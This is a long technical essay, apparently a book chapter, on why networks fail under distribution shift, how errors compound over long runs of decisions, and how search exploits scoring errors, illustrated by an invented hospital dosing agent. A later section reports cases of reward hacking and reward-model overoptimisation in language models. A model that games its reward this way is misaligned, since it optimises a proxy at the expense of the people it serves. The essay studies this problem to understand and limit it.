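The network that is more accurate on old data is surprisingly often the more accurate one on new data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested over 3,000 models on pairs of old and new data sources. When they plotted the two accuracies on a suitably stretched scale, the points usually fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNet and its replication, and for 98.4% on satellite images from later years. For wildlife cameras in new places, it accounted for 88% among models first trained on ImageNet and 54% among the others.

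The line relating networks' accuracy on the original source to their accuracy on the new one helps a developer choose between networks, but it gives the error on the new source only if somebody has already tested other networks there. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that where accuracies fell on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agreed also fell on a line, with nearly the same slope and position. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so developers could estimate the new accuracy from unlabelled cases.

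Neither pattern held on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals used to test tumour detection. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training images ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The images differ between hospitals mainly in how laboratories stain and scan the tissue. Of these tests, this one is the most relevant to the dosing agent, and in it a good held-out result gave almost no assurance of accuracy at a new hospital.

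Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that the relation between performance at familiar hospitals and at a new one can reverse on Camelyon17. They took ten networks trained with different seeds and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all of the ten, the versions that did better at the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. The pattern disappeared when they kept only the versions with ten passes and plotted all the networks together, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They found similar reversals, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. In such cases, a developer who uses data from the familiar hospitals to decide when to stop training will choose the wrong version for the new one.

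Wrong labels can also cause a reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained networks on coloured digits in which the colour was a shortcut. When some training labels were wrong, the networks that fitted them exactly showed a reversed relation. Stopping training before the networks had fitted the wrong labels restored the usual relation.

An average can also hide reversals within the new data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports subsets, sometimes more than half of the new cases, where models with higher accuracy on the old data tended to have lower accuracy on the new. According to MIT's account of the work, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis), some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients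 at another. The method searches for subsets where the usual positive relation between old and new accuracy fails, so the reversal may well be weaker or absent in a group that a developer picks in advance.

It is unclear how common reversals are outside benchmarks. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the straight lines appear because popular benchmarks leave out the shifts that make shortcuts harmful. If so, the lines partly result from how researchers chose their tests, and a developer shouldn't assume that one will hold at the new hospital before testing there.

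### The checks, in order

Developers should first list the agent's operating conditions, meaning the wards, types of patient, drugs, measuring devices and doses it may have to deal with. They can then count the training cases for each condition. Where there are none, they need to collect some or not use the agent there. The list will miss anything nobody thought of, and the National Academies point out that new phenomena, such as new diseases, turn up even within the stated conditions. The agent may also operate outside those conditions if it relies on another learned component to recognise them, because that component makes errors too.

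The next check tests each subgroup and each site separately. Small subgroups need extra cases, because even with no errors in 30 cases, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 9.5%. To test across sites, developers have to keep all the data from some hospitals out of training. The number of hospitals then matters more than the number of patients. If the network does well at five hospitals picked at random, the same calculation shows that it could still do badly at up to 45% of all hospitals. This check also misses groups that the records don't identify and combinations of conditions that nobody examined together.

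Stress tests can find some of the remaining problems. Developers change a part of the input that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the recorded time of day, and check whether the network's output changes. They have to test the exact network they plan to use, and test again after retraining, because a new random seed can produce a different shortcut. Stress tests only find shortcuts that somebody suspects. D'Amour and colleagues found that results on different stress tests for language models were mostly weakly correlated, so passing one is weak evidence that the network would pass another.

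Once the agent is running, developers can monitor its inputs, for instance by training a classifier to tell last month's cases from the training cases. If the classifier succeeds, the inputs have changed, though perhaps harmlessly. The relation between inputs and labels may have changed even if it fails. Deciding whether a single case is too unfamiliar is a separate problem. Some methods predict accuracy from unlabelled new data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they failed when groups differed in a strong shortcut but did reasonably well on groups without one.

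The last check, labelling a random sample of deployment cases, is the only one that measures the deployment error directly. The hospital could pick one random hour from each of 1,000 stays and record whether the dose caused a fall. If the error rate were still 0.2%, the sample would contain about 2 mistakes, compared with about 21 in the kidney hospital. With 21 mistakes, the exact upper limit on the error rate would be about 3%.

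But such a sample would contain only around ten cases from a group that makes up 1% of patients, and no outcomes for doses the agent withheld. It would also cover only the period it came from, and the agent's earlier doses help determine which cases it receives later. The hospital therefore has to keep drawing new samples for as long as it uses the agent.

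## Counting errors over a long run of decisions

The invented hospital's agent makes 48 decisions per stay, and its network was wrong on 0.2% of held-out cases. If errors are independent and the rate stays the same, the chance that a stay contains at least one error is

1 − 0.998⁴⁸ ≈ 9.2%

Researchers call the number of decisions in one run the horizon, H, which is 48 here. The held-out test only showed that the error rate was below 0.29%, and at 0.29% the chance of at least one error in a run would be 13%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developers would need an error rate of about 0.02% per decision, a tenth of the rate they measured.

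For a stay of 48 decisions, each with a 0.2% chance of error, the union bound puts the chance of at least one error at no more than 48 × 0.2% = 9.6%, even if the errors are dependent. If the network misjudges a few patients for hours on end, the errors fall in fewer stays, with many in each.

Both calculations assume that the error rate remains 0.2% throughout the stay. A wrong dose can put the patient in a condition that the training cases didn't include, and the held-out test doesn't measure the error rate there.

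### How one error leads to others

The theory of this problem is most developed for imitation. Suppose the hospital trains another network to output the dose directly by copying what doctors did in the same situation (behaviour cloning). Doses come in a few fixed sizes, so the network's choice either matches the doctor's or doesn't. On held-out hours it differs 0.2% of the time, but those hours all come from patients whom doctors had been treating from the start. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the harm from such a network can grow with the square of the horizon.

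To see why, let each hour have a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the patient's blood pressure is dangerously low. Imagine a doctor and the network treating two identical patients, and assume that the doctor always makes the same choice in the same situation. Until the network first departs from the doctor's choice, both patients are in the same condition. The network's error rate at hour i is therefore still εᵢ, its rate on doctors' patients. By the union bound, the probability that it has departed by hour t is at most

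ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ

An hour costs at most 1, so the expected extra cost of hour t is no more than this probability. Adding up all H hours counts each εᵢ at most H times. If ε is the average of the εᵢ, then

total extra cost ≤ H·(ε₁ + … + ε_H) = εH²

For the hospital, this is 0.002 × 48² ≈ 4.6 hours per stay, compared with 0.096 if each error affected only its own hour.

The extra cost reaches 4.6 only if the network makes all its errors in the first hour and the patient never recovers. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a quick estimate for errors spread evenly over the run. The first error comes at hour t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the remaining H − t + 1 hours are then lost. For the hospital, this gives 2.3 hours. Recovery makes the figure much lower:

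| After a wrong dose | Expected bad hours per stay |
|---|---|
| Only that hour is bad | 0.096 |
| Each hour, the patient has a 1 in 4 chance of returning to normal | 0.36 |
| The patient never recovers; errors spread evenly over the stay | 2.3 |
| The patient never recovers; all errors in the first hour | 4.6 |

In all four rows, between 9% and 10% of stays contain an error. The held-out error is also the same in every row, so the developers can't use it to tell which row describes their hospital.

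### When recovery is possible

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use a number u to describe recovery. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the network has an error rate of ε on the situations that it brings about itself, then

total extra cost ≤ u·H·ε

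In the proof, the expert first makes every decision in the run, and the network then takes over one decision at a time, beginning with the first. Each handover changes the outcome only if the network disagrees with the expert at that step, and then adds at most u.

If a doctor can always undo the harm of a wrong dose within three hours, u is at most 3 and the limit is 0.29 hours per stay. If a wrong dose can do permanent damage, u can be as high as 48 and the limit returns to 4.6 hours. This is one reason for an agent to ask a doctor before taking an irreversible step.

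The ε in this formula is the error rate on patients whom the network has been treating, but the developers measured their 0.2% on patients treated by doctors. If the training data include no examples of a doctor rescuing a patient from a bad dose, the network may be unable to do it, even if every doctor could.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed a training method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), to make the error small on the network's own situations. It works as follows:

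1. Record the expert at work and train a network to copy the recorded choices.
2. Let the network make the decisions, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new network on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and at the end keep the network that does best on validation runs.

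The expert can make some of the decisions in the early rounds, because a poor network wastes time in situations that a better one would never reach. But Ross and colleagues found that leaving every decision to the network after the first round often works best.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the resulting policy as robust to distributional drift, but the guarantee is narrower. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to H, at least one of the networks has a loss on its own situations of at most

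ε_N + a term of order 1/H

where ε_N is the average loss, over all the situations from every round, of the best single network in the class. This version of the theorem assumes unlimited data in each round. With only a few runs per round, the proof needs a number of rounds that grows with H², which is 2,304 for the hospital before constant factors. It also assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and the loss of a deep network doesn't have that shape. If no network in the class can copy the expert in all those situations, ε_N is large and the guarantee has little value.

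DAgger also requires a lot of work from the expert. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert, and it did better than earlier methods on both. A half-trained network's mistakes are harmless in a game, but in the hospital, step 2 would give real patients the doses it chose. The developers would therefore need a realistic simulator or a doctor who checks every dose before the patient gets it. If a doctor checks the doses, patients stay closer to the situations that doctors' own decisions lead to, so the network learns less about its own mistakes.

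### What no method can avoid

DAgger gets from H² to H only where recovery is possible. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no method can do so in every problem. Suppose there are S possible situations and the learner sees N runs by the expert. For any learning method, some problem exists in which the expected extra cost is at least of the order of

S·H² / N

This bound holds even if the learner can ask the expert questions during its own runs, as in DAgger. The proof uses a problem in which the learner sometimes meets a situation that never came up in training. It doesn't know what the expert would do there or where each action would lead, so it has to guess, and a wrong guess spoils the rest of the run. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the expert is consistent, so asking the expert questions doesn't help in the worst case.

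Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound is stronger evidence than the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that εH² is tight. That example assumes the network has an error rate of ε, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would learn the task perfectly from a single run.

A learner that knows the consequences of every action can plan its own way back after a mistake. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, compare this to a driver who has left the road and knows how to steer back onto it. They prove that the best possible error growth is then H^1.5 instead of H², provided there are at least three situations. At H = 48, that is about seven times smaller, ignoring constants. But it requires exact knowledge of how the world responds, and the hospital's developers are using a neural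 network because they don't have that knowledge.

### Log loss and the horizon

These results made it look as though behaviour cloning pays a heavy price for long runs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the price disappears if training uses the log loss and certain conditions hold:

- the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation
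- some network in the class copies the expert perfectly
- the network uses the same weights at every step, so a longer run doesn't mean more to learn
- the total cost of a run is at most R, however long the run is

If the class contains M networks and the developers have n complete runs by the expert, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

total extra cost ≤ 8R·ln(2M/δ) / n

The limit doesn't explicitly include H, whereas the standard analysis of behaviour cloning, which counts wrong choices, gives a limit with an additional factor of H. If the agent can lose up to 1 every hour, then R = H and the limit grows in proportion to H, as DAgger's does when recovery is easy.

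The proof deals with whole runs instead of single decisions. The log loss summed over a run is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network would have made all of the expert's choices, so minimising it picks the network that makes the expert's runs most probable. With n expert runs, the chance that the network departs from the expert anywhere in a run shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whatever the length of the run, and a run with a departure does at most R worse than the expert's. This chance is the same whether the expert or the network is making the decisions, because the two runs are identical up to the first departure, so a bound proved for the expert's situations also holds for the network's.

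This is consistent with the εH² limit, which is calculated from a given error rate per decision. Foster and colleagues start instead from the number of recorded runs and directly bound the share of stays that contain any departure.

The formula gives no useful guarantee for the hospital's network. With about 21,000 training stays and a network compressed to 80,000 bits, the upper limit is roughly 1,000 bad hours per stay, far more than the 48 hours a stay lasts. The formula does show how the need for data grows with the horizon.

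Foster and colleagues also proved that asking the expert questions can't improve on this rate in general. They construct a problem with two situations and two actions in which every method falls short of the expert by an amount of order H/n, even though a single mistake adds at most 1 to the shortfall. Asking can still help in particular problems. If the expert's first move is hard to copy but a poor first move is easy to correct, DAgger can learn the correction without mastering the move. Asking also helps if the right rule for each hour is unrelated to the rules for other hours. The lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues allows for such rules, so it can contain H² without contradicting the newer result.

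### Where the penalty comes back

Real experts rarely meet these conditions. Two doctors may prescribe different doses for the same patient, and one doctor may not be consistent from day to day. Foster and colleagues prove that, for an expert whose choices vary, the extra penalty can shrink as slowly as H/√n when the penalty for each hour can be as high as 1. Doubling the horizon H then requires four times as many recorded stays n for the same result, even if the learner can ask the expert questions.

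Doctors also use information that the records lack, such as how pale a patient looks, so no network that reads only the records can copy them perfectly. If the best network in the class has an error rate of ε₀ per decision, the limit for ordinary behaviour cloning contains the term R·H·ε₀, which is again ε₀H² when every hour counts. More data doesn't reduce this term. Foster and colleagues can remove the factor H here too, but only under the stronger assumption that some network comes close to the expert over whole runs.

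Foster and colleagues' experiments favoured the theory by design, because the experts were neural networks and the imitators had the same architecture, so a perfect copy always existed. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer runs did not noticeably increase the loss in performance. In a language task, where a network had to close open brackets in the right order, performance got worse as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex expert.

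### Doses on a continuous scale

So far, we have counted the network's choice as either the same as the expert's or different. If the dose can be any number of milligrams, the network will practically never match the expert's dose exactly. It might give 4.98 mg instead of 5 mg, and the outcome then depends on whether such small deviations die out or grow.

They can grow exponentially even in systems that look safe. Suppose x is the patient's deviation from normal pressure, a is the deviation from the normal dose, and the next hour's value is

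x′ = 0.5x + a

If nobody changes the dose, every deviation halves each hour. If the doctors kept x at zero throughout the recordings, the records contain no response to a deviation, so a network could fit them perfectly and still respond with a = 0.7x. The deviation an hour later would then be x′ = 1.2x, and over 48 hours a deviation of 0.01 would grow by a factor of about 6,300, to 63.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove a much more general result in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They construct families of problems in which the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, and the expert follows a smooth, consistent rule. In these problems, any imitator that also follows a smooth, consistent rule can have an error in use that is exponentially larger in H than its error on the expert's data.

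The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert's rule is stable in its own world but unstable in the other, and the recordings aren't enough to determine which world the learner is in. Doing nothing would be stable in both worlds but would copy either expert badly. Any smooth rule that copies well will destabilise one of the two worlds. This result depends only on the form of the learned rule, so a better training algorithm can't fix it.

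Foster and colleagues' result doesn't apply here, because it needs a real chance that the network matches the expert exactly. But the exponential growth is a worst case. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, and its performance held up over long runs. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert's runs are varied enough to include many small deviations. If the system is unstable on its own, however, they prove that no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can rule out exponential growth.

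### Acting in chunks, and adding noise

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse two remedies that robotics engineers already use. In action chunking, the network takes one observation and outputs several actions, which the robot carries out before the next observation. If the system settles down on its own, this is less risky than it seems, because a deviation shrinks even while the robot ignores it. In the example above, four hours without a response reduce it to a sixteenth. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the error in use is at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's data, whatever the horizon. The chunks can be fairly short, because the length needed grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability.

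In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate. Predicting long sequences but carrying out only the first action did not, so the benefit came from taking several actions without new observations. In a simulated running task that isn't stable on its own, chunking made performance much worse. Robot arms often have the necessary stability because a fast inner controller moves the arm to a commanded position. A seriously ill patient has nothing comparable, and a dosing agent that ignored the monitor for four hours would be dangerous.

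The other remedy is for engineers to add random noise to some of the expert's actions before they take effect, while recording the actions the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert recovers from small deviations. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing such runs with undisturbed ones. They prove that, if the system and the rules are smooth and the expert's control is stable, the error then grows at most in proportion to the horizon, rather than exponentially. Unlike DAgger, this method takes only one round of data collection and never puts a half-trained network in control. In the running task, it did about as well as DAgger, but recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic.

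For the hospital, this would mean deliberately giving some patients slightly wrong doses. Existing records may already contain similar errors that happened by accident, such as late doses or faulty pumps, along with what the doctors did next. Developers often remove these cases as data errors, although they may be the most useful ones for an agent that has to recover from its own mistakes.

### Agents built on language models

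The first stage of training a language model is behaviour cloning with the log loss, where the experts are the people who wrote the text. The model chooses from a fixed list of tokens and uses the same weights for each, so the results on continuous actions don't apply and some of Foster and colleagues' conditions hold. But writers don't all continue a sentence in the same way, and no model copies them perfectly. If a task gets a single score at the end, R stays constant. Foster and colleagues' limit for varying experts then still doesn't grow with the horizon, as long as the model can represent those experts.

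A language model agent reads its own earlier output before each new step, so a mistake becomes part of its next input. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a network predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The previous item is always correct in training, but in use the network has to rely on its own previous answer, so one slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip reverses it. With an error rate of 0.2% and 48 items, the expected number of wrong answers in use is 2.2, compared with 0.096 in training conditions.

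In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own runs, including those with mistakes. This resembles DAgger, except that the model gets a score instead of the expert's correction. Developers can measure how well a given agent recovers from mistakes by testing it on the same step of a task, with a correct history in some trials and a history containing planted mistakes in others, and comparing the error rates on that step. If they only compare early steps with late ones, they can't separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of a long input.

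### Constant hazard and time horizons

The simplest model of a long task assumes that the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of it, whatever has happened before. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed this constant-hazard model for AI agents in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If T₅₀ is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

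2^(−t/T₅₀)

This is the calculation from the start of the section with a different unit of length. At an error rate of 0.2% per decision, the hospital's network has a 50% chance of making 346 decisions in a row without an error. For a 99% chance, the run can be no longer than five decisions.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of task they can complete. Its 50% time horizon is the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five. The length is the time a skilled person would need, so it is not the number of decisions H. Under constant hazard, the horizons for different success rates have fixed ratios:

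| Required success rate | Longest task, as a share of T₅₀ | If T₅₀ were 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 52 seconds |

An agent that completes half of the ten-hour tasks it attempts may therefore be reliable only on very short tasks. The last two rows depend entirely on the model, since measurements at 50% and 80% success rates contain little information about failures as rare as one in a thousand.

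The ratio of the 80% time horizon to the 50% horizon offers a rough check on the model, which predicts 0.32. If mistakes made further mistakes more likely, the risk of failure would rise during a task. Success would then stay high for longer and fall more steeply, and the ratio would be above 0.32. A mixture of easy and hard tasks lowers the ratio. If an agent could never do one task in ten, whatever its length, and had a constant hazard on the others, the ratio would be 0.20. These effects can cancel out, so a ratio near 0.32 doesn't prove that errors don't compound. To find out, developers need records of complete runs that show when each mistake happened and whether the agent recovered from it.

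## When the agent searches for what the network rates highly

An agent that compares many options and takes the one its network rates highest can run into more errors within a single decision. Choosing this way favours options that the network overrates, so the network can be accurate on a typical option and badly wrong about the chosen one.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the invented hospital's network scores each dose on how well it should work. For one patient, 50 doses would work equally well, and the correct score for each is 60. The network's scores are right on average, but each has its own random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of 50 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the middle, so the dose the agent picks has a score of about 69, even though its correct score is still 60.

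Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name and showed that it doesn't require equally good options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the proof in a few lines. Write s for an option's score and v for its true value, and let c be the chosen option and b the one that is truly best. Then

s_c − v_c ≥ s_c − v_b ≥ s_b − v_b

The first step holds because v_b is at least as large as v_c, and the second because s_c is the highest score. The right-hand side is zero on average, because the scores are unbiased and the scoring errors don't affect which option is truly best. The chosen option's score is therefore, on average, either correct or too high.

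### More options, larger errors and heavy tails

Doubling the size of the errors doubles the overrating. The effect of the number of options depends on how common extreme errors are. The table compares bell-shaped errors with heavy-tailed ones, where the chance of an error above x falls only as 1/x³. Both kinds have the same mean and standard deviation, and all options have the same true value.

| Options compared | Overrating, bell-shaped errors | Overrating, heavy-tailed errors |
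|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 155 |

With bell-shaped errors, the overrating grows very slowly with the number of options n, roughly as √(2·ln n). With heavy-tailed errors, it grows as the cube root of n. The average squared error on a held-out test isn't enough to determine which kind of error the network makes.

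Real differences between the options reduce the overrating, but less than one might expect. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the average overrating is still 0.54 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler's paper originally gave this figure as 0.22, and they corrected it in 2007. Errors that all options share don't change the ranking. If a faulty cuff raises every dose's score by ten points, the same dose still ranks first.

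The choice itself can still be a good one. Suppose the true values of the 50 doses also vary, with the same standard deviation of 4 points as the errors. The best score is then about 12.7 points above the average, and half of that is real, because with bell curves the expected true value is

average + (score − average) × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting scores by mixing them with a prior estimate. If all the scores are equally noisy, the same dose still ranks first, but it may no longer look good enough to give. If some scores are unusually noisy, the correction moves those options down the ranking.

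When the errors have heavy tails, the top score usually comes from an extreme error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved two results about an agent that accepts only options scoring above a threshold and keeps raising that threshold. If the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently light tails, and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, the average falls back to that of an option picked at random.

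### Why the held-out guarantee lapses

The 0.29% limit from held-out data applies only to doses that doctors choose. When the network's scores help to select the dose, the chosen doses come from a different source. Picking the best of many networks on one test set causes the reverse problem, because the test data then help to select the network.

Part of the guarantee survives if the agent draws its candidates from the doctors' habits. The chosen dose can be an error only if at least one candidate is, so with N candidates and an error rate of 0.2%, the union bound gives

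error rate on chosen doses ≤ N × 0.2%

The bound is 10% for 50 candidates and vacuous for 500 or more. If the agent also considers doses that no doctor would have given, the test provides no bound.

The danger is greatest when no option is good. Suppose all 50 doses are dangerous for a patient, and the network wrongly rates 2% of dangerous doses as safe. If its errors on different doses were independent, the probability that it would rate at least one of the 50 as safe would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%, and the agent would then give that dose. Neighbouring doses probably share errors, which would lower this figure. The agent's ordinary search can find the same kind of error that an attacker looks for deliberately by altering a network's inputs.

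### Planning with a learned model of consequences

A planner tests sequences of actions in a network, often called a world model, that predicts their results. If the network wrongly predicts a good result for some sequence, the planner is likely to choose it. Researchers call this problem "model exploitation".

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) examines the failures of a planner trained inside a fixed world model, including on a task where a simulated robot arm has to move a cube. In some of these failures, the gripper missed the cube, but the model had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. A better search would only find more of these wrongly predicted grasps.

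*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that such errors are hard to exclude. It calls a model exploitable if the model reverses the true order of some pair of policies. For any sufficiently rich set of policies, such as all policies that choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies tie, either under the model or in reality. This shows only that a wrongly ranked pair exists. The planner may never choose between those two policies, and the difference between them may be tiny.

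The same paper therefore also limits how large a reversal can be. Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the predicted and the true probability of any next event. H is an effective horizon, the total weight of all steps when later ones count for less. Rearranging the paper's formula shows that if the model prefers one policy and reality the other, the smaller of the two preferences is at most

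H(H − 1) / (1/δ + H − 1)

or roughly δH² when δ is small. With H = 48 and δ = 0.002, this is 4.1 good hours per stay, close to the 4.6 hours in the worst case for imitation. But δ is a worst-case quantity, and a held-out average of 0.2% doesn't show that it is small. If the model is completely wrong about one dose that doctors never tried, δ is 1 and the limit rises to 47 hours.

Planners don't always exploit errors in their models. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual results for a policy that swings up a jointed pendulum in simulation, using three random seeds and ten test runs for each. The differences were small, even though the method searches for the actions with the highest predicted return. The paper suggests this is because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans after every step. The comparison covered only one task, and the paper notes that models of other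 environments may be less accurate.

### Training against a learned reward

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer, and then train the language model to score highly on it. The language model can then learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early case in which a GPT model, trained to score highly on a learned measure of positive sentiment, steered every text towards a wedding party. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

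*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the first careful measurement of this effect. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against the proxies and recorded how the gold reward changed.

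They used two kinds of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling takes n answers from the language model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning uses the proxy's scores to update the language model's weights. They measured how far each method moved the distribution over answers from the original model's, using d = √KL. KL is the divergence used in the PAC-Bayes bounds, here between the new distribution and the original. For best-of-n, the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

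The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. These curves fitted the gold reward:

- best-of-n: d·(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·ln d)

In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

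Independent, bell-shaped errors in the proxy would have slowed the rise in gold reward but not reversed it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may also prefer answers that are far too long. They also found weak evidence that proxies with the same held-out loss were equally robust to optimisation, so held-out loss may be some guide to robustness, but it doesn't show where gold reward peaks.

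### Measurements on newer models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest gold reward reached. This maximum grew linearly with √(ln M), which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit to ln M was almost as good.

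They also proved an upper limit on the average gain, for true values that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of 2pM draws from a bell curve is about √(2·ln(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean, so the arithmetic of the optimiser's curse also limits how much a search can gain. Raising K beyond what the data support doesn't raise this limit, and it gives the search more room to exploit errors. Aouad and colleagues didn't test human preferences or actual reinforcement learning.

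In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. As the number of candidate answers grew, accuracy first improved and then got worse, while the reward model's score kept rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, degrades in a similar way.

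### Limiting the search

The simplest remedy is to search less, by comparing fewer options, planning fewer steps ahead or staying close to familiar actions. *Back on Track* (2026) uses the third approach for robots. Its planner tries variations on the action an existing policy would take, because implausible actions lead the world model into situations where its errors are easy to exploit. The robot carries out only the first part of the best plan before the system checks whether it needs another. The method assumes that the existing policy is reasonable and that a good correction is nearby. The agent misses better options that are further away.

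A KL penalty is a softer limit. The developers choose a reference policy π₀, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and train the new policy π to maximise

average score − β·KL(π‖π₀)

A larger β (unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves) keeps π closer to π₀, where the reward model had training data. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this could depend on their settings.

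A policy can have a small KL divergence from a reference policy and still make errors much more often. If the reference policy makes errors in 0.2% of cases, a policy within 0.1 nats of it can make errors in up to 4.6%. Best-of-50 sampling has a KL divergence of 2.9 nats, which alone limits the error rate only to 58%. Counting the candidates shows that the rate is at most 10% (50 × 0.2%).

The penalty can fail completely when scoring errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, so an error above 10,000 occurs once in a trillion answers. A new policy gives such an answer to one prompt in 1,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least 10, although the true quality of 999 answers in 1,000 hasn't changed. Its KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats, which would allow a rise of at most 0.2 if the errors followed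 a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found score distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. They also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. But they doubt that errors are independent in practice, and the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves supports them. A score with fixed limits, such as a predicted probability, rules out errors of 10,000. It doesn't protect the dosing agent's patients, because overrating a dose's safety by 0.5 can be enough to make the agent choose it.

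### Pessimistic scores and ensembles

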